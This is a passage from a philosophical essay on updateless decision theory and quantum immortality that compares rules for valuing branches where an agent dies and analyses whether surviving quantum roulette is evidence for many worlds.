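The computer engineer Wei Dai described the idea on the discussion site LessWrong before it had a name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being S, the decision algorithm of an AI. S receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. A world is a program that calls S at certain points, much as a spreadsheet calls a function that adds up a column. If S returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls it with input X runs differently from then on, so S is choosing for all of those programs at once.

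The agent's preferences are about how the programs run. If the agent judges what happens in each program independently of the others, its preferences reduce to a weight for each program and a utility for each way the program could run:

score of policy f = Σ wᵢu(Eᵢ(f))

Here wᵢ is the weight of program i, and Eᵢ(f) is the history that results if the agent follows policy f, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. In Dai's 2009 version, S works out the best output for each input separately. Dai revised this in 2010 so that S chooses the whole policy at once. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes out the revised procedure, which computes the expected utility of every policy, stores the best one, and looks up the action it gives when an observation arrives. The revision matters when copies with different inputs have to coordinate, which none of the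 cases below requires.

The formula has no step for updating. When an ordinary agent learns something, it sets the probability of the excluded worlds to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. Dai's agent can ignore programs that its output doesn't affect, but it never changes the weights.

Dai illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so if the predictor is always right, the two policies score:

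Pay on heads: (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 10,100) = 5,050

Refuse on heads: (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 100) = 100

An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, because it then considers only the heads world, where paying just costs $100. A UDT agent will pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common decision theories lead an agent to refuse at this point, even though it would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

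UDT agents still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white balls and must state the chance that the next one is red. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the agent answers 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The UDT agent reaches them because its policy can depend on what it observes, even though it never changes the weights it gives to the possible orders of the balls.

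Dai doesn't discuss survival in the post, but the theory is easy to apply to it. When a player dies in some branch, the program that produces the branch keeps running but never calls S again. The program still has a history, to which the agent assigned a utility before the game began. The survivor-only rule removes such branches by dividing by the surviving weight. An ordinary agent does the same when it updates, but the rule does it before anyone has died. UDT's formula has no such division, so with independent preferences it gives the total-measure rule. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) offers a helpful way to think about this: "You're all your copies at once," including the ones that are about to lose.

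Dai suggests that agents should by default consider the largest ensemble, in which every mathematical structure exists, because nobody can rule it out. An agent would then try to improve whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions, as far as it can reason about them. Nobody can carry out this calculation. Dai lists two unsolved problems: how to handle uncertainty about mathematics itself, and how to translate vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical structures. The argument about survival depends on very little of this theory.

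### Survival as a constant

Suppose an agent does care whether at least one continuation of it survives, quite apart from how much weight the survivors have. We can give this concern a value K and add it to the score:

score of policy f = K × s(f) + Σ wᵢuᵢ(f)

Here uᵢ(f) is short for u(Eᵢ(f)), and s(f) is 1 if some continuation survives under policy f and 0 if none does. A big world contains every possible continuation of the agent, so s(f) is 1 for every policy. In the small case from the beginning, where the player dies with weight 1/2 and otherwise adds 10 to a life worth 100, the scores are:

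Decline: K + 100

Play: K + 55

Declining is better by 45 whether K is zero or a billion. If K were infinite, both scores would be infinite, and the agent would still have no reason to play.

Guaranteed survival can't favour accepting a risk over declining it, because the guarantee applies equally to both choices. People drawn to big-world immortality nonetheless treat it as a reason to accept. The more certain it is that some continuation survives whatever the agent does, the less that fact can affect the decision. The options differ only in how much weight the good and bad outcomes have.

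Szegedy's K, a large penalty for total death, could matter if only quantum branches count. A device that depends on a quantum coin would then leave a survivor in some branch, while one that depends on a digit of pi might leave none, and K was a way of valuing that difference. If every computation is real and having the right memories is enough for survival, some continuation escapes even the pi device. K then never applies, so it gives no reason to prefer quantum coins.

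Nesov argued similarly in the original discussion of Szegedy's game that if the branches are independent, an average over many real worlds is the same sum as an average over merely possible ones, so the players might as well use an unknown digit of pi. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes him as saying that people find it comforting that everyone survives in one of the worlds, but "there is no term in the expected utility calculation that corresponds to the sentiment". When someone in *quantum russian roulette* proposed a large negative value for certain death, the reply was that anyone who holds this value should include it in the calculation, which discussions of the game hardly ever do. The term K includes this value in the calculation, where it cancels out.

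The same post explains well why the sentiment still feels so important. It draws a gamble as a branching tree and marks some of the people in it as "really me". Intuitively, if one person in the tree is really me, exactly one of that person's successors must be too. With many worlds, we can always obey this rule by tracing a line through the branches where the player lives, and the people who die then seem to be someone else. In a single world where the player dies, there is no successor to continue the line. The two trees therefore feel completely different, although the utility calculation is the same. The post concludes that the intuition is mistaken, because the process that produces a sense of self can be duplicated, and then no single successor is the real one.

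The constant-term argument removes a reason for playing, but it doesn't refute the survivor-only rule. That rule divides by the surviving weight instead of adding a bonus for survival, so it has no constant term to cancel. The case against the rule has to come from what it leads an agent to do.

### A preference that reverses when the coin lands

The following case is a new one, and neither it nor the calculations based on it come from Dai, Nesov or the other writers mentioned. A fair quantum coin divides an agent's future into two halves of equal weight. On tails, nobody dies and everyone has a life worth 40. On heads, the agent must choose between two options:

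- *Option A:* half of the heads weight dies instantly, and the survivors have lives worth 100.
- *Option B:* everyone lives, with lives worth 90.

If the coin has come up heads, an agent that follows the survivor-only rule chooses A, because every survivor of A has a life worth 100 and every survivor of B has a life worth 90.

Now suppose the same agent decides before the toss what it will do on heads. Under A, the survivors are a quarter of the original weight with lives worth 100 and half with lives worth 40:

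Plan A: [(1/4 × 100) + (1/2 × 40)] ÷ 3/4 = 60

Plan B: [(1/2 × 90) + (1/2 × 40)] ÷ 1 = 65

Before the toss, it prefers B. The total-measure rule, with death at 0, favours B both times.

| Rule | When the agent chooses | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor-only | Before the toss | 60 | 65 |
| Survivor-only | After heads | 100 | 90 |
| Total-measure | Before the toss | 45 | 65 |
| Total-measure | After heads | 50 | 90 |

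In between, the agent has learned only that the coin landed heads, and it already knew that its choice would matter only in that case. But before the toss, the survivor-only rule averages over survivors on both heads and tails. The many people with good lives on heads raise that average above the poorer lives on tails, so losing half of them lowers it. After the toss, the rule averages only over the survivors on heads, and the loss no longer affects the average.

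The reversal depends on how well off the people on the tails branches are. If each of their lives is worth t, then before the toss the agent prefers A whenever t is more than 70. With t at 95, A scores about 96.7 and B scores 92.5. It's strange that conditions on the tails branches should decide between A and B, since the choice has no effect there.

Armstrong (2011) explains in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that an agent violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory if its ranking of two options depends on an outcome they share. Such an agent changes its mind when part of a gamble is settled, and outsiders may be able to exploit this by selling it something and later buying it back on terms that are worse for the agent.

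In this case, an outsider could offer to bind the agent to B before the toss, for a fee that lowers the value of every life by 4. The agent accepts because it expects to choose A otherwise, and it values B with the fee at 61 and A at 60. After heads, the outsider offers to release it for a further fee of 9. The agent accepts again, because A now gives its survivors 87 and B gives them 86. It ends up with A, as it would have without any deal, but its survivors have 87 instead of 100 on heads and 36 instead of 40 on tails. An agent that foresaw the second deal would refuse the first, but it would then end up with A, which it considers worse than B before the toss.

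This doesn't prove that the survivor-only rule is irrational. Finkelstein thinks it can be reasonable to disagree with one's own successors. UDT can also make the rule consistent, since Dai's general version lets the agent have any preferences about the whole list of histories, including a preference for the highest average among survivors. A UDT agent with this preference would choose B before the toss and stick to it after heads, so nobody could exploit it in this way, but it would still average only over survivors.

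### What averaging over survivors implies

Averaging has a worse consequence, which follows from simple algebra. Suppose an agent's continuations have a total weight of W and an average value of a. If a branch with weight d and value v disappears, and nothing else changes, then:

change in the average = d(a − v) ÷ (W − d)

This is positive whenever v is less than a. The survivor-only rule therefore counts the loss of any below-average branch as a gain.

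Under plan B, half of the weight has lives worth 90 and the other half, on tails, has lives worth 40, so the average is 65. If everyone on tails died instantly, the average would rise to 90. The rule therefore treats their deaths as an improvement of 25, even though the agent considers their lives much better than death and nobody benefits. Under the total-measure rule, the same deaths are a loss of 1/2 × 40 = 20. That rule counts a death as a gain only if the agent thinks the life would have been worse than death, however well the agent's other continuations are doing.

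In Kaufman's deadly lottery, removing people with good lives also improved the result under the survivor-only rule, but the agent at least had a chance of winning something. Here the removal alone raises the average. Once the worst branches are gone, some of the remaining ones fall below the new, higher average. If the agent keeps removing these, only its best branches will be left, and it will have become Finkelstein's Optimist, who judges a game solely by its largest reward.

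A commenter in *quantum russian roulette* objected that average utilitarianism would recommend killing everyone except the happiest person. Others replied that killing people makes the rest miserable, and that nobody would be happy living under such a policy. These replies are sensible when everyone lives in one society, but they are much weaker for separate branches, because the people in one branch never encounter the deaths in another, and instantaneous, unexpected deaths leave no time for fear. An agent could still dislike the policy itself, but then it would be judging branches by something other than their survivors' average.

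This seems a strong reason to reject the survivor-only rule. The rule appeals to people who think an agent loses nothing when it dies in one branch and carries on in another. But it also implies that the agent is better off without most of its good futures, which hardly any of those people would want.

The same algebra shows what a UDT agent would do if it averaged over its survivors in every program. Suppose it faces a gamble that it survives with probability p. Its life is worth L if it declines and L + g if it plays and survives, and a is the average over all its continuations if it declines. Playing raises the overall average exactly when:

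p(L + g) + (1 − p)a > L

This is the total-measure rule with death valued at a instead of 0. The agent acts as though dying were worth as much as an average life of its own. In the small case, where p is 1/2, L is 100 and g is 10, the two options tie when a is 90, the same value of death at which they tied under the total-measure rule.

So an averaging UDT agent doesn't always play. It declines if its average life across all the programs is worth less than 90 and plays if the average is higher. This is odd, because most of those lives belong to copies in remote programs that have no connection with the gamble, yet the agent would be more willing to die if it learned that those copies were doing well.

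### Whether measure should bind an agent

These calculations assume the weights wᵢ. UDT specifies how an agent should use its weights, but not which weights it should have. Dai had raised this problem eight years earlier on a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist.

In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) imagined two universes with identical histories up to a certain time. Universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has 0.1. An experiment will then give result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". If you weigh the universes by measure, the bet is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = $8, so you should take it. But you could refuse because you only care about what happens in universe B. Measure seems to affect the decision only if it is already part of your utility function. Dai added that someone could rationally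 refuse even if B had no measure, since B would still exist as an abstract possibility.

The cryptographer Hal Finney replied that, in the theory, the chance that you will have a certain experience is proportional to its measure. Without that link, the theory wouldn't predict anything. Someone who cares only about universe B is like a gambler who bets everything on one result when the other has a 90% chance. Finney thought this might be rational in a sense but would have bad consequences in practice.

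Dai answered that such gamblers don't last long in a single universe, but those who care only about B do very well in B. They do badly in A, just as Finney would do badly in B, so the two positions are symmetrical. Finney disagreed because he thought a high-measure world is simply one that people are more likely to experience. He added that if we simulated two worlds on a computer and labelled them 0.9 and 0.1, the labels would make no difference to the inhabitants, but running the first simulation nine times as often might plausibly make its inhabitants' experiences more likely. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs, and that it still wasn't obvious why anyone should care nine times as much about their world.

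Finney is right that a theory of many universes needs some connection between measure and experience if it is to explain what we observe, but that doesn't show that an agent must care about universes in proportion to their measure. It's also hard to apply Finney's account to a fatal branch, which contains no later experience for the player to be likely or unlikely to have. Dai thought that utility should depend on what happens in the outside world, since otherwise everyone would want to run simulations of their favourite experiences forever. Dai also noted that people write wills and set up foundations although they will never see the results. These points, like Papineau's secret garden, are reasons to count branches where the agent is dead.

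By the end of the exchange, Dai had proposed dropping objective measure. In his proposal, all possible universes exist, and measure is how much each agent chooses to care about each one. This choice affects how the agent should act. For example, Dai thought that an agent using the Speed Prior, which favours universes that a computer could generate quickly, should act as if it expected large-scale quantum computing to be impossible.

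George Levy then applied the discussion to quantum suicide. Levy argued that if your utility is your own probability of existing, every decision becomes conditional on your continued existence. Someone who considers only their own measure would then be justified in playing a deadly lottery and living a life of leisure, but not in working overtime. Someone who considers the measure and welfare of their family should avoid the lottery, work overtime and buy life insurance. Levy concluded that the answer depends on the point of view.

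The second half of this is convincing, but the first half doesn't follow from its own assumption. If an agent's utility were just its measure of existence, playing at even odds would halve its utility, so it would refuse to play. The lottery looks attractive only because Levy first conditions on survival, which resets the agent's probability of existing to 1.

### Choosing which worlds to care about

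Dai returned to the subject after publishing the new decision theory. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I'm in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
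4. All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

The first three readings all seemed arbitrary to Dai. Before making any observations, an agent has no information about which world is real or how real it is, but it must still start with a particular set of weights. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This reading extends Greaves's caring measure from quantum branches to all possible worlds, though Greaves thought that rational agents should all care in the same proportions.

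Dai admits that this may just turn the problem into one more hard problem about values. One commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about worlds that obey simple scientific laws, when it would be much more pleasant to give all the weight to worlds where everything happens to go well. Someone replied by asking whether you would start spending all your money on lottery tickets if you became convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, you probably already care about the worlds where the tickets lose.

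The same test applies to the deadly lottery. A player in Szegedy's game who gives all the weight to the winning branches will happily play, but would be just as happy with the harmless version. As before, a player who gives any weight to the losing branches, and would rather lose the stake than die, will prefer the harmless version.

So no fixed set of caring weights can make the deadly version better. The survivor-only rule ranks it higher because the rule's weights change with the option. It counts the losing branches only if the losers live. An agent can reasonably care more about some worlds than others, but under this rule the agent stops caring about a world because they are about to die there. The rule is therefore hard to defend as just another choice of what to care about.

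### Weighting by simplicity

The usual proposal for weighting all computations favours simple programs. If a program is n binary digits long, its weight is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves it. A world that obeys our physical laws only until next Tuesday gets low weight, because its program needs extra instructions. Dai objects that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language designed for the purpose could make almost any particular world short to describe, and nothing we could know before making observations determines which language to use.

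A world may also contain infinitely many people, so a finite weight for the whole world isn't enough. A scheme called UDASSA weights each moment of experience by the length of the shortest program that describes the world and then picks out that moment, with longer programs giving less weight. The random duplicates in Loew's version of immortality form so rarely that specifying when one appears would take an enormous number of digits, which suggests that they have practically no weight.

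However, a shorter program can pick out such a copy by describing the original person and then adding an instruction to find the first exact copy in the later chaos. If the instruction takes 20 binary digits, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight. The true figure depends on the programming language, so nobody knows whether such survivors are negligible or merely rare. But they would form whether or not the agent took a particular risk, so they belong with the constant K and can't make up for the weight the agent loses by playing.

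The scheme also lets people change their own weight. A civilisation that built the largest monument in its universe would be easy to pick out, so its inhabitants' lives would get more weight. If weight measured how real those lives were, everyone would have a reason to compete to build the largest monument. On the caring reading, an agent can decide that a monument doesn't make anyone's life more important, but it then has to judge which differences do matter, and it loses the precise formula that made the scheme attractive.

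### How selfish agents count their copies

In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a version of UDT for agents that may have copies, selfishness can mean more than one thing. This matters if someone accepts the argument so far for agents that care about the outside world but says the survivor-only rule was meant only for selfish ones.

A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, who may be either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. On tails, it creates both. Beauty and Snow White have identical minds and don't know how the coin landed. Each person who exists can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin came up tails. If both exist, they will make the same choice because they reason identically.

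Suppose two agents agree about the coin and differ only in their values. The first adds up everyone's winnings, so it counts the tails result twice. Its expected gain at price x is 1/2 × [2(1 − x) − x], so it buys at any price below £2/3. The second averages the winnings. Its expected gain is 1/2 × [(1 − x) − x], so it buys only below £1/2.

Armstrong considers two ways Sleeping Beauty could be selfish. If she is "physically" selfish, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she also cares about Snow White when the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, because Snow White has the same mind.

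| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish agent buys below £2/3, like the agent that adds. The psychologically selfish agent buys below £1/2, like the one that averages.

The second row is the important one for survival because it shows that an entirely selfish agent can still count worlds where it doesn't exist. Sleeping Beauty doesn't exist in that world, and if she is physically selfish she doesn't care what happens there. But the world keeps its probability of 1/4 and contributes a zero to the sum. Without it, the remaining probabilities would be rescaled to 1/3 and 2/3, and her expected gain would be 2/3 − x. The break-even price stays at £2/3 only because not existing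 and not buying are both worth 0 in this example. In quantum roulette, death is worth 0 but life is worth 100, so dropping the branch where the agent dies changes the decision.

Psychological selfishness is closer to the survivor-only rule, since it values whichever copy exists, and it has a similar weakness. If an averaging agent cares about other people as well as its copies, the price it will pay for the coupon depends on how many other people there are, even though they have no connection with the coupon. By Armstrong's formula, the most it will pay is £0.50 with nobody else, about £0.57 with one other person and about £0.64 with eight, approaching £2/3 as the number grows. In the same way, remote copies affected the averaging UDT agent's willingness to die.

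Selfish values cause a deeper difficulty for UDT. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) calls values "indexical" if they depend on who or where the agent is, such as wanting a reward to come to *me*. Two copies who each want this want different things, although their minds are identical. Before the copying, the original may want both to do well, but afterwards each would take from the other. An agent that could edit its own values would have a reason to remove this conflict in advance. UDT avoids the problem by giving the agent one fixed utility function over all the programs from the start. The post notes that people seem to have indexical values, but leaves open what they should do about them.

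Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. Similarly, the agent with the quantum coin would choose, before the toss, to become one that picks B on heads. An agent that already used the total-measure rule, with death valued at 0, would not need to change.

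## Asking what your own survival is evidence of

An agent that has survived very long odds has to decide what to believe before it faces its next risk, and that belief can affect whether it takes the risk. In Szegedy's sixteen-player game, an agent that followed the survivor-only rule and valued its life at $1 million had to be more than 54% confident in many worlds before it would play. Suppose an agent like this is only 10% confident, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then survives a danger that kills fifteen times out of sixteen. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under many worlds than under a single world. If survival is certain under many worlds and has a 1/16 chance under a single world, the odds become 16 to 9. The agent is now 64% confident and will accept a gamble it would have refused before.

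Whether many worlds really does make the agent's survival more likely, in the sense that matters for evidence, is a matter of dispute.

### Does a survivor learn that many worlds is true?

Tegmark proposed quantum roulette as a test of many worlds, the only one he could think of that was possible with existing technology. The player first watches ten rounds from a safe place and sees a random mix of results, as the main interpretations all predict. The player then takes part in ten more. If the quantum state collapses, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Tegmark thought that under many worlds the player would be certain to experience surviving them all, and could then reject collapse at a confidence level of about 99.9%. The probability that many worlds is true also depends on what the player believed beforehand, so it can differ from that figure. On Tegmark's reasoning,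 someone who gave many worlds a 1% chance before the test would end up at about 91%.

The player could never convince anyone else. In branches carrying almost all the weight, the assistant sees the player die. Even an assistant who sees ten survivals has seen an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance under either theory, and so has learned nothing about which is true. Tegmark found this ironic, but it is also a reason for doubt, because the player watched the same ten results and is now nearly sure of one theory.

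Papineau denied that the player learns anything about many worlds either. As O'Brien reports the argument, seeing a spin come out up doesn't confirm many worlds. The theory guarantees that some version of you will see "up", but nothing guarantees that you will be that version. Similarly, many worlds guarantees a survivor, but the player has learned something more specific, that they are that survivor, and this is no likelier under many worlds than under collapse.

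The disagreement is easier to see if we write down how probable the evidence is after ten rounds.

| What the survivor counts as evidence | Many worlds | Single world |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the player's memories survived | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| I survived, counting each branch by its weight | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| I survived, given that I am alive to ask | 1 | 1 |

Only the top row favours many worlds. The bottom row applies the idea behind quantum immortality to both theories, since nobody observes their own death in a single world either.

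Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion by counting people. Suppose 200 out of 10 billion people play one round at even odds. In a single world, about 100 of them survive. Under many worlds, half of the players' measure survives, which is equivalent to 100 people. Either way, surviving players make up about one in 100 million of the people alive, so finding that you are a surviving player favours neither theory.

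Mallah allows an exception. If you were the only observer who had ever existed, and you survived many rounds and then lived for a long time, your survival would support many worlds. In a single world there would probably be nobody left, whereas under many worlds some branch would always contain you.

We can derive a formula from Mallah's definition of effective probability that covers both cases. Let s be the chance of survival and b the amount of experience that a survivor goes on to have. Let a be all the experience that happens whatever the result, including other people's lives and the player's own life before the game. Survival then multiplies the odds in favour of many worlds by:

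(a + b) ÷ (a + sb)

With 10 billion bystanders, a is much larger than b and the result is almost exactly 1, which means survival is almost no evidence. With no bystanders and a very long life after the game, a is much smaller than b and the result approaches 1/s. After ten rounds, 1/s is 1,024, the figure Tegmark's argument depends on. If the lone player's life is equally long before and after the game, the result is only about 2.

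Even the lone survivor gets no reason to continue. Mallah points out that another round would still halve the remaining measure.

Turchin thinks sufficiently long odds change what survival is evidence of, even when there are bystanders. The argument appears in the comments on *A Perspective if AI Doomers are Probably Right*, a forum post by Turchin and James Miller. If a thousand people play ten rounds each, about one should survive, and that person would be wrong to credit quantum immortality. But Turchin doesn't consider luck a good explanation for surviving odds so long that probably nobody would survive even if everyone on Earth played. Turchin suggests 30 rounds, though about seven of eight billion players would survive that many. It would take about 40 rounds to bring the chance of any survivor below 1%.

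By the formula, surviving 40 rounds is still not evidence for many worlds if the rest of humanity was never in danger, because such survivors are equally rare among observers under both theories. It is, however, very strong evidence that the device doesn't work. The chance of surviving 40 rounds with a working device is about one in a trillion, and few devices have so small a chance of being faulty.

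A commenter on the same post offers another comparison, an imaginary law of nature under which you only experience branches where nobody has given you a fedora. If you have never received one, your life so far fits this law, but you have no reason to believe it. Turchin replies that the fedora law is an arbitrary addition to physics, whereas surviving branches follow from many worlds. Many worlds does imply surviving branches, but it also implies branches without fedoras. In both cases, the extra assumption is that the other branches don't count.

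### The parallel with fine-tuning

Several constants of physics seem to have values that suit life, since almost any significant change to them would apparently leave a universe without life or complex structure. Some philosophers and physicists explain this by supposing that there are vastly many universes with different constants, and that observers can only exist in the rare ones that permit life. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that a multiverse makes it likely that *some* universe permits life, but no more likely that *this* universe does.

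*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that Papineau's denial has the same form as White's objection. White accuses his opponents of replacing "this universe permits life" with "some universe does", and Papineau accuses his opponents of replacing "I survived" with "someone did". O'Brien concludes that either both objections succeed or both fail. Philosophers still disagree about White's objection. It is particularly awkward for people who believe in many worlds, because they already accept a multiverse of some kind, and its branches will have different physical constants if quantum fluctuations influenced those constants. O'Brien finds signs that Carroll, Wallace and even Papineau regard this way of explaining fine-tuning as viable.

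A defender of Papineau could reply that the player existed before the game, whereas we did not exist before the constants took their values. The player can therefore treat their own existence as background knowledge and ask how likely this particular person was to survive. O'Brien answers that this reply assumes there is a fact about which later person is the original player, and whether there is one depends on the account of identity.

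On Parfit's and Sider's accounts there is no such fact. After a spin measurement the player has two successors, and each learns something by discovering which one they are, because they could have been the other. If one outcome kills the player instantly, there is only one successor, so "I am the survivor" is as uninformative as "the survivor is the survivor". The only evidence left is that there is a survivor, which is certain if many worlds is true.

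David Lewis's account supports Papineau. If two people were there all along, the survivor learns which of them they were, and that discovery is no more likely if many worlds is true. But the account relies on a fact about identity that no experiment could detect. O'Brien quotes Carroll rejecting any "mystical essence" that makes someone the same person over time, and notes that Wallace suspects there is no fact of the matter. Peter Lewis doubts that the player has anything to be uncertain about beforehand, even on this account.

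A delay before death would also help Papineau, because a losing successor would then exist for a while and the player could have been that successor. O'Brien sets such cases aside and adds that it can be unclear whether there is a delay. If vacuum decay began five billion light years away and is about to reach us, we may have been on a doomed branch for five billion years, or the branching may reach us only when the bubble does. Sebens and Carroll think there is no fact about which description is correct.

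O'Brien's argument is a serious problem for Papineau, but Mallah avoids it. Mallah accepts fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse but rejects survival at roulette as evidence for many worlds. These positions are consistent because the two cases differ in their bystanders, and the distinction doesn't rely on any fact about which person is which. A single universe with the wrong constants would have no observers at all, so a in the formula is zero, but when a player loses at roulette, billions of other people are still there. O'Brien's reactor story falls in between, because everyone on Earth shares the same fate, but the people who died before anyone built the reactors still count as bystanders.

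Mallah's approach depends on the assumption that you should reason as if your present experience were a random sample of all the experience there is. The same assumption leads to an argument against immortality.

### The argument from age

If we were immortal, almost all our moments would lie in extreme old age, yet we find ourselves young. If a theory implies that people live for a million years at undiminished weight, only one moment in 10,000 would fall in the first century of life. Someone who gave this theory a 99% chance and an ordinary lifespan the other 1% should lower the theory's chance to about 1% on noticing that they are under 100. If life were endless, the share of moments in the first century would be zero, and Mallah concludes that finding ourselves there rules out a theory that implies this.

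Tegmark made the same point more briefly in the note that Mallah quotes, writing that if the argument for immortality were sound, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". Mallah concedes that immortals would also be young at first, and that those who reasoned this way while young would be wrong. But they would make up a vanishingly small share of all experience.

Standish (2009) opened a discussion of Mallah's paper on the mailing list where Dai and Finney had debated measure. Standish objected that Mallah's argument predicts we should all be newborn babies. Others wondered why Mallah would expect to be an adult, when some people alive at 4 have died by 30. Mallah answered that death reduces a person's total measure but branching does not, and if 10% of people die between 4 and 30, being 30 is only slightly less common than being 4. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood,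 so most moments belong to adults.

Quentin Anciaux and Stathis Papaioannou had a deeper objection, that one should reason only from one's present moment to the next. Anciaux saw no sense in a measure over all the moments of a life. Papaioannou imagined having survived something extremely risky as a child. Most of Papaioannou's moments across the branches would then be childhood ones, but an adult can't jump back into them. Only moments that follow directly from the present one can come next. On this view there's no reason to be surprised at being young, because everyone who reaches old age is young first.

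Papaioannou's account is right about what to expect next, but the argument from age is about which theory best explains something you have already observed. A 30-year-old can accept that account and still wonder why they are only 30 if nearly all experience belongs to the very old. Mallah, who keeps these questions apart, said in the discussion that talk of random sampling is misleading when applied to one's own future, because nothing random happens there and the agent only has to decide how much it cares about each successor.

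On the relative view, surviving roulette is evidence for many worlds, as Tegmark claimed, if many worlds guarantees a next moment and a single world does not. Under random sampling, survival is usually no evidence for many worlds, but youth is evidence against immortality. A believer in immortality who uses the relative view to explain being young can therefore also treat survival as evidence for many worlds. Someone who rejects both this conclusion and the claim that youth is evidence against immortality needs a different rule.

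Random sampling is also controversial. It is the basis of the doomsday argument, which treats the number of people born before you as evidence about how many people there will ever be. Many people find it hard to believe that they could learn humanity's future that way. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* asks why we should spread belief evenly over our possible locations in other cases but not under many worlds. Without an agreed answer, the argument from age is good evidence against immortality, but not the disproof Mallah takes it to be.

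### Endless survivors with a finite life expectancy

The argument from age is also compatible with there being survivors of every age. Suppose everyone reaches 80, and that the weight of the survivors then halves each year. Counting each year at the weight of the people who begin it, the years beyond 80 add up to:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The average life is therefore about 82 years. Survivors have about a millionth of the original weight at 100 and about 10⁻³⁰ at 180, and their weight never reaches zero. But only about 2.4% of all experience comes after 80, so being younger than that is unsurprising. Mallah accepts that there could be an endless tail like this, but denies that it should be called immortality. A commenter in *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* similarly recommends giving very little attention to outcomes with tiny amplitudes.

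In this example, an 80-year-old who counts every branch has about two years left on average. One who each year discards the branches in which they died will always expect another year, even though the survivors are the same in both cases.

The sum stays small only because the danger persists. Suppose instead that one 80-year-old in a thousand gets a treatment that adds a million years of life. This adds 1,000 years to the average lifespan, and about 93% of all experience then belongs to people over 80. Deutsch is optimistic because he thinks most very old survivors would owe their lives to good medicine. But if that medicine reached enough people and worked for long enough, it would strengthen the argument from age.

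### A bet on a digit of pi

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what you should expect to cause your survival if you are certain to survive. In the forum version, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know, and go to sleep. Someone then flips seven quantum coins. You survive if your guess was right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise, you die without waking.

The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. A commenter worked out what a survivor should believe:

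P(guess was right, given survival) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93.4%

Going to bed gives you no evidence about a digit of pi. But suppose you are convinced of quantum immortality, so you are sure you will wake up. If the person who wakes should be 93.4% confident in the guess, it seems that you should be equally confident before you go to sleep.

Turchin also considers another argument. The digit is the same in every branch, so if your guess is wrong, it is wrong in all of them. Some branch will still have seven heads, and you are sure to wake up there. Your guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, so when you wake up, there should be a 90% chance that the coins saved you. The first calculation compares all the people who wake up, while this one follows a single person forward and assumes that each path must continue.

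Turchin and Miller see three ways out:

1. Give up on estimating the probabilities, or ignore quantum immortality.
2. Accept that quantum immortality lets you predict a digit of pi.
3. Accept a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help you survive are already more likely to show up now.

They find the first two so unsatisfactory that they think the third deserves serious consideration. But there is a simpler diagnosis. Imagine 1,280 people who each make an independent guess. About 128 guess correctly and survive. Of the 1,152 who guess wrongly, about 9 survive because of the coins. So 128 of the 137 survivors (93.4%) guessed correctly, compared with 10% of everyone who went to bed. These figures conflict only if someone going to bed treats survival as already certain, when its weight is about 10.7%. Papineau calls this mistake premature renormalization. The first way out is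 therefore much easier to accept than it looks, because it requires giving up only the certainty of survival and keeps the ordinary probabilities.

The puzzle models someone who expects AI to destroy humanity and also expects to survive. In the example, this person sees a 10% chance that the danger is much smaller than they think and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity gets extraordinarily lucky. If people do survive, the fears were probably mistaken according to the Bayesian calculation, but humanity probably got lucky according to the other. Turchin and Miller point out that the difference could affect pessimists' reputations, since later generations would think them wise if humanity survived by obvious luck and foolish if the danger had never been serious. It could also affect investments, which only pay off if the investor survives. A pessimist who expected to survive by luck might buy shares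 in AI companies, because AI would then have become extremely powerful.

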